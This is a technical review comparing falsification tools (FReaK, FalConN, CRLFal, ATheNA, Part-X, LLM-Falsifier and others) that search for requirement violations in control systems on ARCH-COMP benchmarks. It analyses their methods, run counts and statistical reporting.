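ARIsTEO fits equations to a few runs, then uses them as a simulator and searches for violations by trial and error. Other hybrids learn the dynamics, the rules by which the system's state changes over time, and give them to a solver that computes the worst input. These methods run the system under test to collect data and to confirm the violations.

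Two such tools, FReaK and FalConN, were tested on the same benchmark, a levitating magnet. FReaK found violations of all three of the magnet's requirements in every attempt. FalConN needed an average of only 3.0 and 2.4 runs to violate two of them, but it could choose inputs that no controller could follow. On the third requirement, which is a fairer test, FalConN found a violation in six of ten attempts.

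### The magnet and its requirements

The magnet floats above a coil. A neural network controls the current in the coil to bring the magnet to a chosen height, called the reference. A test is a reference signal lasting 40 seconds, with values between 1 and 3. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, define the three requirements:

- 3% settling: whenever the magnet is further from the reference than 0.005 plus 3% of the reference, it must return to within that tolerance in 2 seconds and stay there for a full second.
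- 4% settling: the same rule with 4% in place of 3%. The wider tolerance makes it harder to violate.
- Overshoot: with the reference between 1.95 and 2.05, the magnet must rise above 3.2 within the first second. Between 1 and 1.5 seconds it must begin a half-second stay between 1.75 and 2.25. From 2 to 3 seconds it must remain between 1.825 and 2.175.

At a reference of 2, the two settling tolerances are 0.065 and 0.085. The overshoot requirement is unusual because a magnet that rises too gently violates it.

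The competition also restricts the reference signal. In the free format, jumps must be at least 3 seconds apart. In the fixed format, the signal consists of exactly three constant segments.

### How equations save runs

Take the vehicle from the earlier example, whose speed at each step is 0.9 times its previous speed plus 10 times the throttle. Starting from rest, its speed after three steps is

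8.1u₁ + 9u₂ + 10u₃,

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the throttle settings. The three coefficients form the gradient: they give the effect of a small change in each setting. All are positive, so the fastest input is full throttle throughout. To estimate the same gradient without equations, a search needs one run as a baseline and three more, each with one setting changed.

Estimating the gradient by changing one setting at a time would take 201 runs for 200 settings, including the baseline run. In a nonlinear system the gradient changes with the input, so the search would have to repeat this at every step. Twenty steps would take 4,020 runs, over the competition's cap of 1,500. A program that has equations for the dynamics can apply the chain rule backwards through the trajectory and calculate all 200 effects without running the system under test.

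Most derivative-free tools need fewer than 201 runs per step because they describe the input with a few numbers and either change those numbers at random or fit a statistical model to the robustness values. But they can't find a violation that requires a more detailed input.

Learning the dynamics also makes better use of each run. A 40-second run of the magnet, sampled every 0.01 seconds, gives about 4,000 heights. A search guided only by robustness reduces them to a single number, whereas a tool that learns the dynamics can fit its equations to all of them. It can also reuse the run to test another requirement, because the magnet's motion does not depend on the requirement.

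### A linear model and an exact solver

FReaK makes a nonlinear system approximately linear by adding variables. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, based it on an idea named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Suppose that at each step

x becomes 0.9x, and y becomes 0.5y + x².

The x² term makes the rule for y nonlinear. If we add a third variable, z = x², then at each step z becomes 0.81z and y becomes 0.5y + z, so all three rules are linear.

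This example works exactly, but many nonlinear systems would need infinitely many extra variables. FReaK uses a limited number, which introduces some error. In the competition it used up to 20, each the cosine of a random combination of the state variables. It then fits a linear rule that advances all of them by one time step. The approximation can be good. *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) reports relative errors below a few percent in its simulations, where two of the models had 70 and 71 variables.

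FReaK next computes the reachable set, which contains every state that the model can reach under some permitted input. For the rule "z becomes 0.9z + u", with z starting at 0 and u between −1 and 1, z lies between −1 and 1 after one step, between −1.9 and 1.9 after two, and between −2.71 and 2.71 after three. If z must stay below 2.5, the lowest possible robustness in these three steps is −0.21, which occurs when u = 1 at every step.

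To find a violation of one of the magnet's settling requirements, the solver must also make choices. It must choose a moment when the magnet is outside the tolerance, and a point at which each possible one-second hold in the next few seconds fails. FReaK represents these choices by binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1, and everything else by linear equations and inequalities. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which a solver can use to find the trajectory with the lowest robustness anywhere in the reachable set, instead of stopping at a local minimum. FReaK then tests the corresponding input and refits the model if necessary, as ARIsTEO does.

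The exact solution can take a lot of computation. Twenty binary variables have about a million combinations and 40 have about a trillion, although a good solver rules out most of them without trying them. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies this program as FReaK's bottleneck. The paper's newer version replaces the binary variables with a weighted form of robustness and weights the fit of the linear model to compensate for inaccuracies. Bak, Hekal and colleagues found that the changes reduced the computation and the number of simulations. The 2025 competition tables give FReaK's simulation counts but not the computation it used to save simulations.

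### A nonlinear formula and a gradient-based solver

FalConN keeps the model nonlinear. Lasse Kötz, Jonas Sjöberg and Knut Åkesson of Chalmers University present it in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*. They argue that a finite linear model is generally inexact for nonlinear systems, and that fitting one is especially difficult when a system has several resting points or repeating cycles. FalConN works as follows:

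1. It runs the magnet once. Every 5 seconds, the reference takes either its lowest or its highest permitted value, chosen at random.
2. It trains a neural network to predict how the magnet's motion changes, given its current state and the reference. This makes the network part of a differential equation, and training adjusts it until the solution follows the recorded trajectory.
3. It converts the network into a short formula by symbolic regression, an evolutionary search over mathematical expressions.
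4. A solver computes the reference signal with the lowest robustness on that formula.
5. FalConN tries the signal on the system under test. If the requirement holds, it adds the run to its data and retrains the network from scratch.

The network is small, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. An engineer who knows some of the physics can write that part as equations and let the network learn only the rest. Kötz and colleagues did not use this option, to keep the comparison with other tools fair.

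The formula loses some accuracy but gives the solver exact gradients and less to calculate. FalConN chooses among formulas by simulating whole trajectories, because small errors in the predicted motion can add up over a run. In one case, the formula with the most accurate instantaneous predictions had a complexity score of 30, but a simpler one with a score of 23 followed the recorded trajectory better.

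Step 4 is an optimal control problem, a calculation of the input over time that minimises some quantity. For the settling requirements, FalConN divides the run into steps of 0.2 seconds. The solver treats the magnet's state and the reference at every step as unknowns, and requires consecutive states to satisfy

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (h/2)(fₖ + fₖ₊₁),

where h is the length of a step and f the rate of change that the formula predicts. Averaging the rates at the two ends of a step is more accurate than using only the first, so the steps can be longer.

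Because the kinks in robustness make its gradient jump, FalConN replaces the minima and maxima that cause them with smooth approximations. For the minimum of m numbers it uses

min(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ −(1/k) ln(e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−kaₘ)).

A larger k makes the formula more accurate but brings back the sharp changes. With margins of 0.05 and 0.02 and k = 100, the formula gives 0.0195, close to the true minimum of 0.02. With k = 2, the value that Kötz and colleagues used, it gives −0.31, which would indicate a violation even though both margins are positive. The smooth minimum also falls with each additional low margin, so the solver can lower it by making the magnet miss its target at many moments instead of only one.

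Despite this, the predictions could be accurate. For one counterexample, the solver predicted a robustness of −2.13 and the magnet's simulator gave −2.01. When FalConN needed more than one round, the most common reason was that the solver had stopped without reaching a solution, not that the learned model was wrong. FalConN still ran the unfinished signal and learned from it, but Kötz and colleagues did not count any violation it caused, although a test engineer would have. Restarting the solver from a different initial guess might avoid some of these runs but would take more computation.

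The paper does not report how long the fitting or solving took. That time matters because the magnet simulation is a small model. Suppose each round took ten minutes. By the earlier break-even formula, three rounds would then be faster than 39 random runs only if each run took more than about 50 seconds.

### Results on the magnet

The table gives the mean number of runs over successful attempts. Every tool succeeded in all ten attempts unless the table lists fewer successes. FalConN had a budget of 10 runs per attempt, and the others had 1,500. The FalConN figures come from Kötz and colleagues, and the rest from the 2025 competition report by Khandait and colleagues.

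| Tool and input format | 3% settling | 4% settling | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, free | 38.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Random, fixed | 277.2 | not tested | 457.1 (8 of 10) |
| ARIsTEO, free | 49.8 (4 of 10) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ARIsTEO, fixed | 96.0 | 62.5 (2 of 10) | 61.9 |
| ForeSee, same results for both | 115.1 | 237.5 (8 of 10) | 0 of 10 |
| FReaK, free | 2.0 | 30.9 | 192.3 |
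| FReaK, fixed | 37.2 | 534.0 | 165.3 |
| FalConN, own inputs | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 (6 of 10) |

FReaK is the most reliable tool in the table. The overshoot requirement is especially difficult to violate in the free format. FReaK was the only 2025 entrant to find a violation in that format, and Khandait and colleagues report that no tool found one in 2026, when FReaK did not take part.

FReaK's advantage is smaller in the fixed format. It needed more runs than ARIsTEO on the overshoot requirement, and 17 to 19 times as many runs on the settling requirements as it did in the free format. One reason may be that its time steps are too long. FReaK normally sets their length by the number of values that describe the input, so ten values over 100 seconds give steps of 10 seconds. By the same rule, three segments over 40 seconds give steps of more than 13 seconds, which are too long to show whether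 a magnet settles within two seconds.

Kötz and colleagues write that FalConN needs orders of magnitude fewer runs than optimisation-based methods that do not model the dynamics. The claim doesn't cover FReaK, which models the dynamics and needed fewer runs than FalConN on 3% settling. The difference also varies among the other methods. FalConN's count is about a hundredth of ForeSee's on 4% settling, but a thirteenth of random testing's on 3% settling in the free format. FalConN's counter starts after its initial run, so each of its counts should be one higher.

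### Inputs that no controller can follow

A bigger problem for the comparison is that FalConN did not have to follow the competition's rules for the reference signal. Kötz and colleagues let the solver choose a new value at every time step, to show that the method does not depend on a particular description of the input. In the resulting counterexamples for the settling requirements, the reference changes so rapidly that the magnet never has time to settle.

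Such a signal can violate both settling requirements whatever the controller does. The tolerance is never more than 0.125 and the magnet's height cannot jump, so when the reference jumps by more than 0.25, the magnet cannot be within tolerance both immediately before and immediately after. If such jumps come at least once a second, the magnet cannot stay within tolerance for a full second. A reference that alternates between 1 and 3 every half second is therefore a counterexample, and anyone could write it down without a simulator.

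The competition prevents this with a minimum gap of 3 seconds, which gives the controller exactly the time the requirement allows, two seconds to settle and one to hold. FalConN's counts of 3.0 and 2.4 are for an easier problem than the one FReaK and the other tools were tested on, and the counterexamples may reveal nothing about the neural controller. As with the cruise control scenarios that began too close to the lead car, the search needs a rule that excludes trivial violations. FalConN could add a minimum gap to its optimal control problem, and a rerun with that gap would give a fair comparison.

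The overshoot requirement has no such loophole, because the reference can move by only 0.1 and the limits apply to the magnet's height. FalConN still had more freedom than the other tools, since it could change the reference every 0.1 seconds. Spreading the runs from its four failed attempts over the six successes raises its count from 4.8 to about 11.5 runs per success. The same correction gives 832 for random testing in the fixed format, and FReaK's counts stay at 165 and 192 because it never failed. This suggests that FalConN needs far fewer runs, but with only ten attempts its true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

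ARIsTEO also did better on this requirement than its mean suggests. In the fixed format its mean was 61.9 runs but its median was 5, so about half of its attempts succeeded within 5 runs and a few long ones raised the mean. Within the first ten runs, ARIsTEO, which uses a linear surrogate and ordinary search, may have succeeded about as often as FalConN.

Kötz and colleagues did not run an ablation. A random search on FalConN's learned formula, with the same limits on the reference, would show how many runs the learned model saves by itself. The remaining difference would be the gradient-based solver's contribution.

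### Giving a neural surrogate to a verifier

Kundu and colleagues' tool, FlexiFal, uses a neural network to predict the state at a given time directly from the initial state and the whole input signal, without the step-by-step equations. To find a violation, the tool looks for a network input for which the predicted state lies in an unsafe region.

FlexiFal can use two kinds of existing program for this, adversarial attacks and verifiers. An adversarial attack follows the network's gradient from a starting input towards the unsafe region and keeps the input within its permitted range. A verifier uses the fact that each unit in the network either outputs zero or passes its value on unchanged, so the whole network is linear once the verifier fixes which units are active. The verifier can then divide the inputs into regions and solve each one exactly, but the number of regions can grow exponentially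 with the size of the network.

FlexiFal's other method, the decision tree, predicts robustness instead of states. It uses no solver for the dynamics, so it is a useful comparison. The table shows some of the results. Each search was limited to one hour. The times for the attack and the verifier exclude training, but the tree's times include data collection, fitting and search.

| Requirement | Random runs that violate it | Network training | Attack | Verifier | Tree, in total |
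|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two connected tanks, first unsafe region | 0.32% | 4.3 hours | 151 s | 2.0 s | 7.1 s |
| Two connected tanks, second unsafe region | 0.83% | same network | 997 s | 4.3 s | 1.9 s |
| Navigation across a grid, hardest region | 0.003% | 3.6 hours | 1,096 s (5 of 10) | no result | 148 s |
| Line of cars under cruise control | 0% | 0.5 hours | 0.5 s | 1.8 s | 1.5 s |

The verifier was very fast on the tanks but ran out of time on the hardest navigation requirement, where the attack succeeded in half its attempts. Kundu and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. Neither easily makes up for the training time. On the first tank requirement, for example, the verifier saved about 5 seconds per search compared with the tree, so a team would need roughly 3,000 such searches to recover the 4.3 hours of training.

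Testing with the neural surrogate found violations of 14 of the 37 requirements, and testing with the decision tree found violations of 33. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of requirement each can handle. The neural surrogate can handle "never enter this region", but not a rule that relates several moments, such as returning to within a tolerance and then staying there, so it could not be used to test the magnet's settling requirements as written. The decision tree could, because it learns from the robustness of complete runs, but Kundu and colleagues did not test the magnet.

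The tree uses more runs of the system under test, and collecting them takes most of the total time. For the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, data collection took 470 of the 537 seconds, fitting the tree took less than one second, and the search took 67. Kundu and colleagues chose the size of the dataset by trial and error, aiming for the smallest that led to a violation. The reported times do not include those trials.

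Once the tree has found a dangerous region, finding more counterexamples takes little extra work. On the F-16, finding one counterexample took 400 runs and 513 seconds, and finding 50 took 500 runs and 650 seconds. The extra counterexamples add little coverage if they all come from the same small region, because many may be variations on a single failure.

### Nested time windows and mode switches

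The settling requirements are difficult for solvers because they contain one time window inside another. The magnet must satisfy them at every moment from 1 to 37 seconds. Each of those moments has several possible starts for the one-second hold, and each start has several moments at which the hold could fail. This gives about 12,000 combinations with steps of 0.2 seconds and about 83,000 with steps of 0.1 seconds. A program can reuse some of the calculations, but Kötz and colleagues still chose the longer steps for these two requirements to limit the size of the problem. They used 0.1 seconds for the overshoot requirement, which covers only three seconds.

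FalConN's solver also finds only local minima, so the result can depend on the initial guess. FReaK's solver doesn't have this weakness, but the worst trajectory on a linear model may be harmless on the real system. The magnet results don't show which combination is better, because the two tools searched different sets of inputs.

Sudden switches, such as gear changes, are another obstacle for FalConN because its neural differential equation describes smooth change. Kötz and colleagues chose the magnet because it was the only system in the 2024 competition with several requirements and no mode switches or discrete states. All their results therefore come from one system with a single input. They leave systems with switches to future work, while FReaK has already competed on the automatic transmission and the line of cars.

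## Random, learned and model-based tools on the same benchmarks

Almost every competing tool has results on ARCH-COMP's transmission and line-of-cars benchmarks, which allows a comparison of random testing, a reinforcement learner, two kinds of linear surrogate and hand-written guidance. Both systems are harder to describe with a single set of equations than the levitating magnet.

CRLFal, the reinforcement learner, joined the competition in 2026 and needed clearly fewer runs than random testing on 11 of the 16 transmission and car requirements. FReaK, which last competed in 2025, needed fewer runs on average than CRLFal on nine of the ten transmission requirements, but CRLFal did much better on three of the six car requirements. Two other tools, which rely on a surrogate and on engineers' guidance, sometimes did worse than random testing.

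### Results with the same inputs

Besides the speed limit AT1, the transmission has four gear requirements, AT51 to AT54. After shifting into first, second, third or fourth gear, the car must stay in that gear for 2.5 seconds. Under AT6b, if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds.

In the other model, the test controls the throttle and brake of the first of five cars, and an algorithm drives the other four. CC1 limits the distance between cars 4 and 5 to 40. CC4 requires these cars to keep returning to a distance of at least 8 and holding it for five seconds. CCx requires every pair of neighbouring cars to stay more than 7.5 apart for 50 seconds.

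The table shows the mean number of runs across successful attempts, with the number of successes in brackets where it was below ten. All figures are for the fixed input format, where inputs may change only every five seconds. FReaK's figures come from the 2025 report by Khandait and colleagues, and the rest come from their 2026 report.

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | FReaK |
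|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit | none | 30.7 | none | none | 472.6 (8) | 4.5 |
| AT51: first gear | 20.5 | 40.7 | 13.5 | 85.9 | 34.0 | 17.7 |
| AT53: third gear | 1.5 | 13.0 | 1.7 | 13.1 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| AT54: fourth gear | 47.9 | 23.3 | 31.4 | 119.0 | 40.4 | 103.0 |
| AT6b: slow engine | 472.2 | 53.3 | 981.8 (4) | 293.6 (9) | 252.4 | 17.4 |
| CC1: largest distance | 16.4 | 5.1 | 8.5 | 32.5 | 38.8 | 3.0 |
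| CC4: repeated distance | none | 43.6 (8) | none | 557.0 (1) | 522.8 (8) | 1,349.9 |
| CCx: all distances | 396.7 (6) | 39.8 | 231.4 (8) | 46.7 (3) | 102.3 | 1,723.6 (7) |

Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. If every run has the same chance of success, ten successful attempts averaging m runs give a 95% confidence interval for the true mean of about 0.59m to 2.1m. CRLFal's mean of 30.7 runs on AT1 could therefore reflect a true mean from 18 to 64. When two tools both succeed ten times, their means have to differ by a factor of about 2.5 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The factor would be smaller for tools whose run counts vary less from attempt to attempt.

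By this rule, CRLFal and random testing are indistinguishable on four of the 16 requirements, including AT51 and AT54. Random testing is clearly better on AT53, because most random inputs violate it, so there is little to learn. CRLFal's biggest advantages are on requirements where random testing rarely or never succeeds.

FReaK's advantage on the transmission is large in the free format, where its mean run counts for the ten requirements add up to 46. In the fixed format they add up to 207, compared with 306 for CRLFal, which has results only in that format. On the cars, FReaK needed about three runs for each of the three easiest requirements, but 48 for CC5, 1,350 for CC4 and over 1,700 for CCx. CRLFal's means for those last three were 4.5, 43.6 and 39.8. The counts exclude both tools' own computation, so they don't show which tool is faster.

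### How CRLFal rewards its agent

CRLFal comes from Gon, Kundu and Ray, who also develop FlexiFal. It uses DDPG, the same learning algorithm as the cruise control study, but the agent chooses inputs during the run instead of fixing the whole scenario beforehand. At each step, the actor network chooses an input, the simulator advances, and a monitor scores the run so far to give the agent a reward. The search stops at the first counterexample or after 100 runs, whereas most other tools are allowed 1,500.

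The reward comes from a program that Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) designed in *CauMon* to overcome a weakness of robustness as a running score. Robustness records only the worst moment so far. Suppose the car in AT1 reaches a speed of 100, brakes to 60 and accelerates again to 90. The running robustness is 20 after the first acceleration and stays at 20. An agent that received this number at every step would get the same feedback for braking as for accelerating again.

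CauMon instead calculates how close the latest moment is to contributing to a violation. For AT1 this distance is 120 minus the current speed, so it goes from 20 to 60 and then to 30. A distance below zero means the latest moment is part of the cause of a violation. The lowest distance so far gives the highest robustness the finished run could still have, so the old score can be calculated from the new one.

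Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a requirement that a car's speed must never stay above 10 for five time units. In their example, the speed exceeds 10 from time 5 and violates the requirement at time 10. The running robustness reaches its minimum around time 14 and doesn't change when the car slows down at time 20. The causation distance is −1 at time 19, while the car is still too fast, and +2 at time 23, after it has slowed down.

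Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications*, use causation for the opposite purpose, to train controllers that satisfy their requirements. A falsifier stops searching at the first violation, so much of the benefit of causation comes before that point. On AT1 the reward does little more than encourage driving fast, and an engineer could have written such a reward without a causation monitor. The monitor is more useful for requirements such as CC4, where it is hard to work out by hand which moments matter.

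### Whether learning explains the low counts

CRLFal sometimes needed so few runs that its agent can hardly have learned anything during them. The agent trains on batches of 64 steps. If it chooses one input per five-second segment, a run of the car model provides 20 steps, so the first batch fills only during the fourth run. By then, half of CRLFal's attempts on CC1 had already succeeded (the median was 3.5 runs). A transmission run provides about seven steps, so the agent would have seen only about 215 steps by the time it violated AT1.

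One possible explanation is that an untrained network already produces useful tests. For example, it may hold the throttle almost steady for a whole run, which independent random settings rarely do. Another is that the agent had some training beforehand. Khandait and colleagues describe a single loop that ends at a counterexample or when the budget runs out, which suggests that the training runs are counted, but they do not say so explicitly. They also report no ablation. Running the same agent with learning switched off would measure what the initial network contributes, and replacing the causation reward with running robustness would measure how much that reward helps.

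*ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019) gives results for falsify, an earlier tool that also used reinforcement learning. Over 50 attempts per requirement, falsify violated all four gear requirements and the magnet's 3% settling requirement in a mean of exactly 1.00 simulation. Because the first run succeeded in all 250 attempts, learning from earlier runs cannot explain these results.

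Ernst and colleagues credit the result to falsify's "incremental strategy" of building an input step by step during the run. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), co-written by falsify's developer Yoriyuki Yamagata, gives an algorithm with no separate training phase. The agent receives a reward after every step and learns during the same runs that search for a violation. Learning within the first run could explain part of the result, and so could inputs that change fast enough to upset the gears whatever the agent does. Uncounted training would also explain the result, but neither the algorithm nor the counts show that it took place.

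The difference could be large. If ten searches shared 1,000 training runs, for example, each count would rise by 100. On AT1, where falsify did not succeed at once, it found a violation in 17 of 50 attempts, and those 17 took a mean of 224.5 runs. Counting the 300 runs used in each failed attempt, falsify needed about 807 runs per counterexample, compared with 30.7 for CRLFal.

### AT1 as a test of search

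AT1 is easy to violate for any tool that tries extreme inputs, so CRLFal's success on it is less impressive than it looks next to random testing. In 2019, Breach described the transmission's inputs with three throttle settings and two brake settings. It started with the 32 combinations in which every setting was at its minimum or maximum, and it violated AT1 in all 50 attempts, with a mean and median of 11 runs. It also violated CC1, CC2 and CC3 in three runs or fewer.

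Ernst and colleagues warn that when Breach consistently needs fewer than 100 runs to violate a requirement, extreme inputs or a short random search would probably violate it easily too. A list of extreme inputs is therefore a better baseline for AT1 than uniform random testing. The case for CRLFal is stronger on the AT6 requirements, where Breach needed about two to three times as many runs, although Breach used its own input format. GLLMPro, which uses a language model to generate tests, found a violation of AT1 on its first run in every attempt.

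A method that doesn't use reinforcement learning can also violate AT1 in about 30 runs. Part-X, an algorithm that divides the input space into regions and fits a Gaussian process to each, violated it in all ten attempts with a mean of 30.5 runs, almost the same as CRLFal. Part-X spent 86% of its running time on simulation, so its low number of runs did not depend on heavy computation between them.

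### When added knowledge does not help

ATheNA combines robustness with a score that an engineer writes for each requirement. For AT1, this score rewards raising the lowest throttle setting in the first 17 seconds and lowering the highest brake setting in the first 25. It makes up 60% of the total, and robustness makes up the other 40%. The engineer's score steers the search in the right direction, since full throttle with the brake off violates the requirement, but ATheNA found no violation in any of its ten attempts in either input format in either year.

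The narrow margin is a likely reason, since even full throttle breaks the limit by only 0.2 with the seven throttle settings of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues. ATheNA's simulated annealing has to bring several settings close to their maximum at the same time. The hand-written score helps little, because raising a throttle setting doesn't change the score unless that setting is the lowest. An engineer who knew enough to write this score could have tested full throttle directly in one run.

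On the fixed format, ATheNA needed clearly more runs than random testing on at least five of the 16 requirements and clearly fewer on none. For AT54, the fourth-gear requirement, the engineers gave robustness no weight, so the search used only their advice that the first three throttle settings should form an upward arc and the brake settings a downward one. In the free format, this search never found a violation, while random testing succeeded in three attempts.

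ARIsTEO's linear surrogate also failed on AT6b in the free format in 2026, finding no violation in ten attempts. Random testing always found one, after 251 runs on average. A surrogate that misrepresents the gears can keep steering the search to the same harmless region, whereas random testing keeps trying other regions.

This failure is less consistent than it appears in the 2026 table. In 2025, ARIsTEO found a violation of AT6b in five of ten attempts and of AT6c, a related requirement, in all ten. In 2026, it found no violations of AT6c. If the tool were unchanged, a reversal this complete would occur by chance about once in 90,000 comparisons. ARIsTEO's settings are the same in both reports, so something else must have changed, perhaps the software version or how the team set up the requirement.

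ForeSee is a good method for requirements that mix units, which it was designed for, but it can fail on others. CC2 concerns only the distance between cars 4 and 5, so ForeSee's special treatment of units doesn't help. In 2026, ForeSee found no violation of CC2 in ten attempts, while random testing always found one, after an average of 12 runs.

Methods that collect data before they search can also waste runs on easy requirements. FlexiFal's decision tree needed 75 runs on AT53, which random testing violates in one or two. The initial runs almost certainly included violations, but FlexiFal used those runs to fit a tree before searching.

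The counts also leave out the work of tuning a tool for each experiment, which Khandait and colleagues acknowledge can take a lot of time.

### What a mean over successes leaves out

Random testing of AT51 in the free format found a counterexample in only one of ten attempts, on run 923. The published mean is therefore 923, which leaves out the nine failed attempts of 1,500 runs each. Including them, random testing took 14,423 runs to find one counterexample. Because there was only one success, the 95% confidence interval for the mean number of runs per counterexample is wide, from about 2,600 to 570,000.

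Comparing results from different input formats can make such errors much worse. When both tools use the fixed format on AT51, random testing needs 20.5 runs, about half of CRLFal's 40.7. The free-format table in the 2026 report repeats CRLFal's fixed-format results beside random testing's single free-format success, which makes CRLFal seem about 350 times as efficient.

ATheNA's mean of 46.7 runs on CCx in the fixed format is misleadingly close to CRLFal's 39.8, because it covers only the three of ten attempts that succeeded. Including the seven failures raises it to about 3,550 runs per counterexample. Including CRLFal's two failures on CC4 raises its mean much less, from 43.6 to 68.6, because each failure used only 100 runs.

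A survival curve would make these differences visible. It shows the share of attempts that have not yet found a counterexample after each number of runs. Failed attempts stay on the curve until they reach their limit, so the curve includes them without requiring a guess about when they would have succeeded. Readers can also compare tools with different limits fairly by reading both curves at the same number of runs. On AT1, all of CRLFal's attempts had succeeded by 100 runs, while ForeSee's median shows that at most four of its attempts had.

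The curve can also help users find a better way to run a tool. ATheNA's mean and median on CCx imply that all three successes came within the first 87 runs. The other seven attempts each found nothing in more than 1,400 further runs, perhaps because simulated annealing becomes less likely to accept worse inputs over time. Restarting the search every 87 runs would reduce the estimated number of runs needed per success from 3,550 to about 250. Three successes are too few to make this estimate precise, but the pattern suggests that restarting earlier would help more than allowing more runs.

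Confidence intervals and survival curves require the number of runs from every attempt, including the failures. The published summaries are also sometimes inconsistent with their own rules. ConBO-LS, an algorithm for testing several requirements at once, has one success on CC4 but a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500. The mean and median would be equal if they covered only that success. The figures fit one success at run 373 and nine failures at 1,500, so this average includes the failures. FReaK's mean of 1,723.6 on CCx exceeds the competition's limit of 1,500, so at least one successful attempt must have exceeded it too.

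### Reusing runs for other requirements

The number of simulations needed to test one requirement can also overstate how many each requirement needs when testing a whole system. FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine that predicts the system's outputs from its inputs, and it can reuse that machine for other requirements. For the transmission, it allows three throttle values and two brake values, chosen every two seconds, which gives about 60 million possible input sequences over 20 seconds. A model checker, a program that searches such a machine systematically, can look for violations among these sequences without simulating the transmission for each one.

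FalCAuN averaged 448 runs on AT1 and 449 on AT6c. Khandait and colleagues do not say whether these counts include runs spent on earlier requirements. If they do, AT6c took only one extra run on average; if not, the two requirements together took 897. FalCAuN also simplifies time and the output values, so the competition's checker could not confirm some of the violations it reported.

ConBO-LS tests the conjunction of all the requirements it has not yet violated, so each run can violate any of them. When it violates one, it removes that requirement and continues. Its limit of 1,500 runs covers all ten transmission requirements together, while the other tools may use up to 1,500 runs on each. A high run count for one requirement may therefore only mean that ConBO-LS violated others first.

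Random testing can use the same runs for several requirements even more easily, because its inputs do not depend on the requirement. In the fixed format, separate random searches for the nine requirements it can violate take about 1,270 runs in total. Checking every run against all nine requirements would take far fewer runs, but still at least 472 on average, because AT6b alone needs that many. ConBO-LS violated AT6b in six of ten attempts, and random testing did so in all ten. ConBO-LS had its clearest gain on AT1, which it violated in five attempts and random testing in none.

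Reusing a model across requirements also doesn't guarantee fewer runs in total. Searching separately for each requirement, FReaK violated all ten transmission requirements in an average of 207 runs in total, and CRLFal did so in 306. Both totals are well below the 1,500 runs that ConBO-LS used whenever it failed on AT1. A team with many more requirements would benefit more from a shared model, provided the requirements concern the same system and inputs.

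### When a search finds no violation

Part-X is the only tool in the 2025 and 2026 reports that estimates how much of the input space violates a requirement. It starts with 20 tests and fits a Gaussian process to their robustness values. It then splits the space into smaller regions, puts more tests where the result is still uncertain, and continues for up to 2,000 runs. Finally, it uses the fitted models to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the violating share.

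For AT1 in the fixed format, Part-X's interval extends from zero to 0.056%. By comparison, 2,000 random tests without a violation would only rule out shares above about 0.15%. Part-X can therefore, in principle, give a tighter limit with the same number of runs, but that limit depends on the accuracy of its fitted models, whereas random testing only requires the tests to be independent.

Only two of Part-X's ten published intervals for the transmission in this format contain the share of random runs that caused a violation. For the second-gear requirement, AT52, both ends of the interval are zero, even though Part-X found violations in all ten attempts. Random testing violates this requirement about once in 74 runs, or 1.4% of the time. For AT6b, Part-X's interval is 3.4% to 19.7%, but random testing needed an average of 472 runs to find a violation, which implies a share of about 0.2%.

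These errors make it hard to rely on Part-X when it finds no violation. It found none for CC4 and estimated the violating share as exactly zero, but CRLFal violated CC4 in eight attempts and FReaK in all ten with the same input format. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse the intervals in depth. Random testing also found no violation of CC4 in 15,000 runs across its ten attempts. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only a violating share above 0.02%.

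## A language model as the source of prior knowledge

LLM-Falsifier, built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, uses a large language model to supply the kind of knowledge that ATheNA's engineers wrote by hand. The model is given no equations for the system under test, but it has learned from its training text that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster.

The language model's prior knowledge cuts the search to a few runs on many of the competition's requirements. However, many of the quickest successes probably come from inputs that a short list of extreme tests would also include. The language model does worse than random testing on several other requirements.

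### One test at a time

The program reads the names and ranges of the inputs from the simulator's files and puts them in a prompt together with the requirement. The language model replies with one test, such as ten throttle and brake settings for the transmission. After the simulator runs the test, the program adds the result to the prompt and asks for another. The search stops at the first violation of the requirement or after 100 runs. The model's weights don't change, so during the search it learns only from the prompt.

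LLM-Falsifier adapts an earlier method, Optimization by PROmpting, which generates several candidates at a time and keeps the best-scoring ones in the prompt. LLM-Falsifier instead keeps the ten latest tests in the order they ran, whatever their scores, so its best test so far drops out of the prompt after ten more runs. This may make long searches harder.

Each result in the prompt includes the test's robustness, the output signals at a few moments, and the critical time, the moment that fixes the robustness value. For the transmission run that peaked at 119.6, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the car was fastest. The program finds it by following the formula inwards:

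- For "always A", it takes the moment when the robustness of A is lowest, and for "eventually A", the moment when it is highest.
- For "A and B", it follows the part with the lower robustness.
- If that part contains another time window, it repeats the search inside that window.

The last rule matters for nested requirements. Suppose that at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds, a signal x must reach zero or more at some point between 1 and 3 seconds later. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' example, the worst starting moment is 2 seconds. The window then runs from 3 to 5 seconds, and x is highest at 3 seconds. That is therefore the critical time, and lowering x slightly then reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54. Lowering it further would eventually stop reducing the robustness, because x would then be highest at some other moment in the window.

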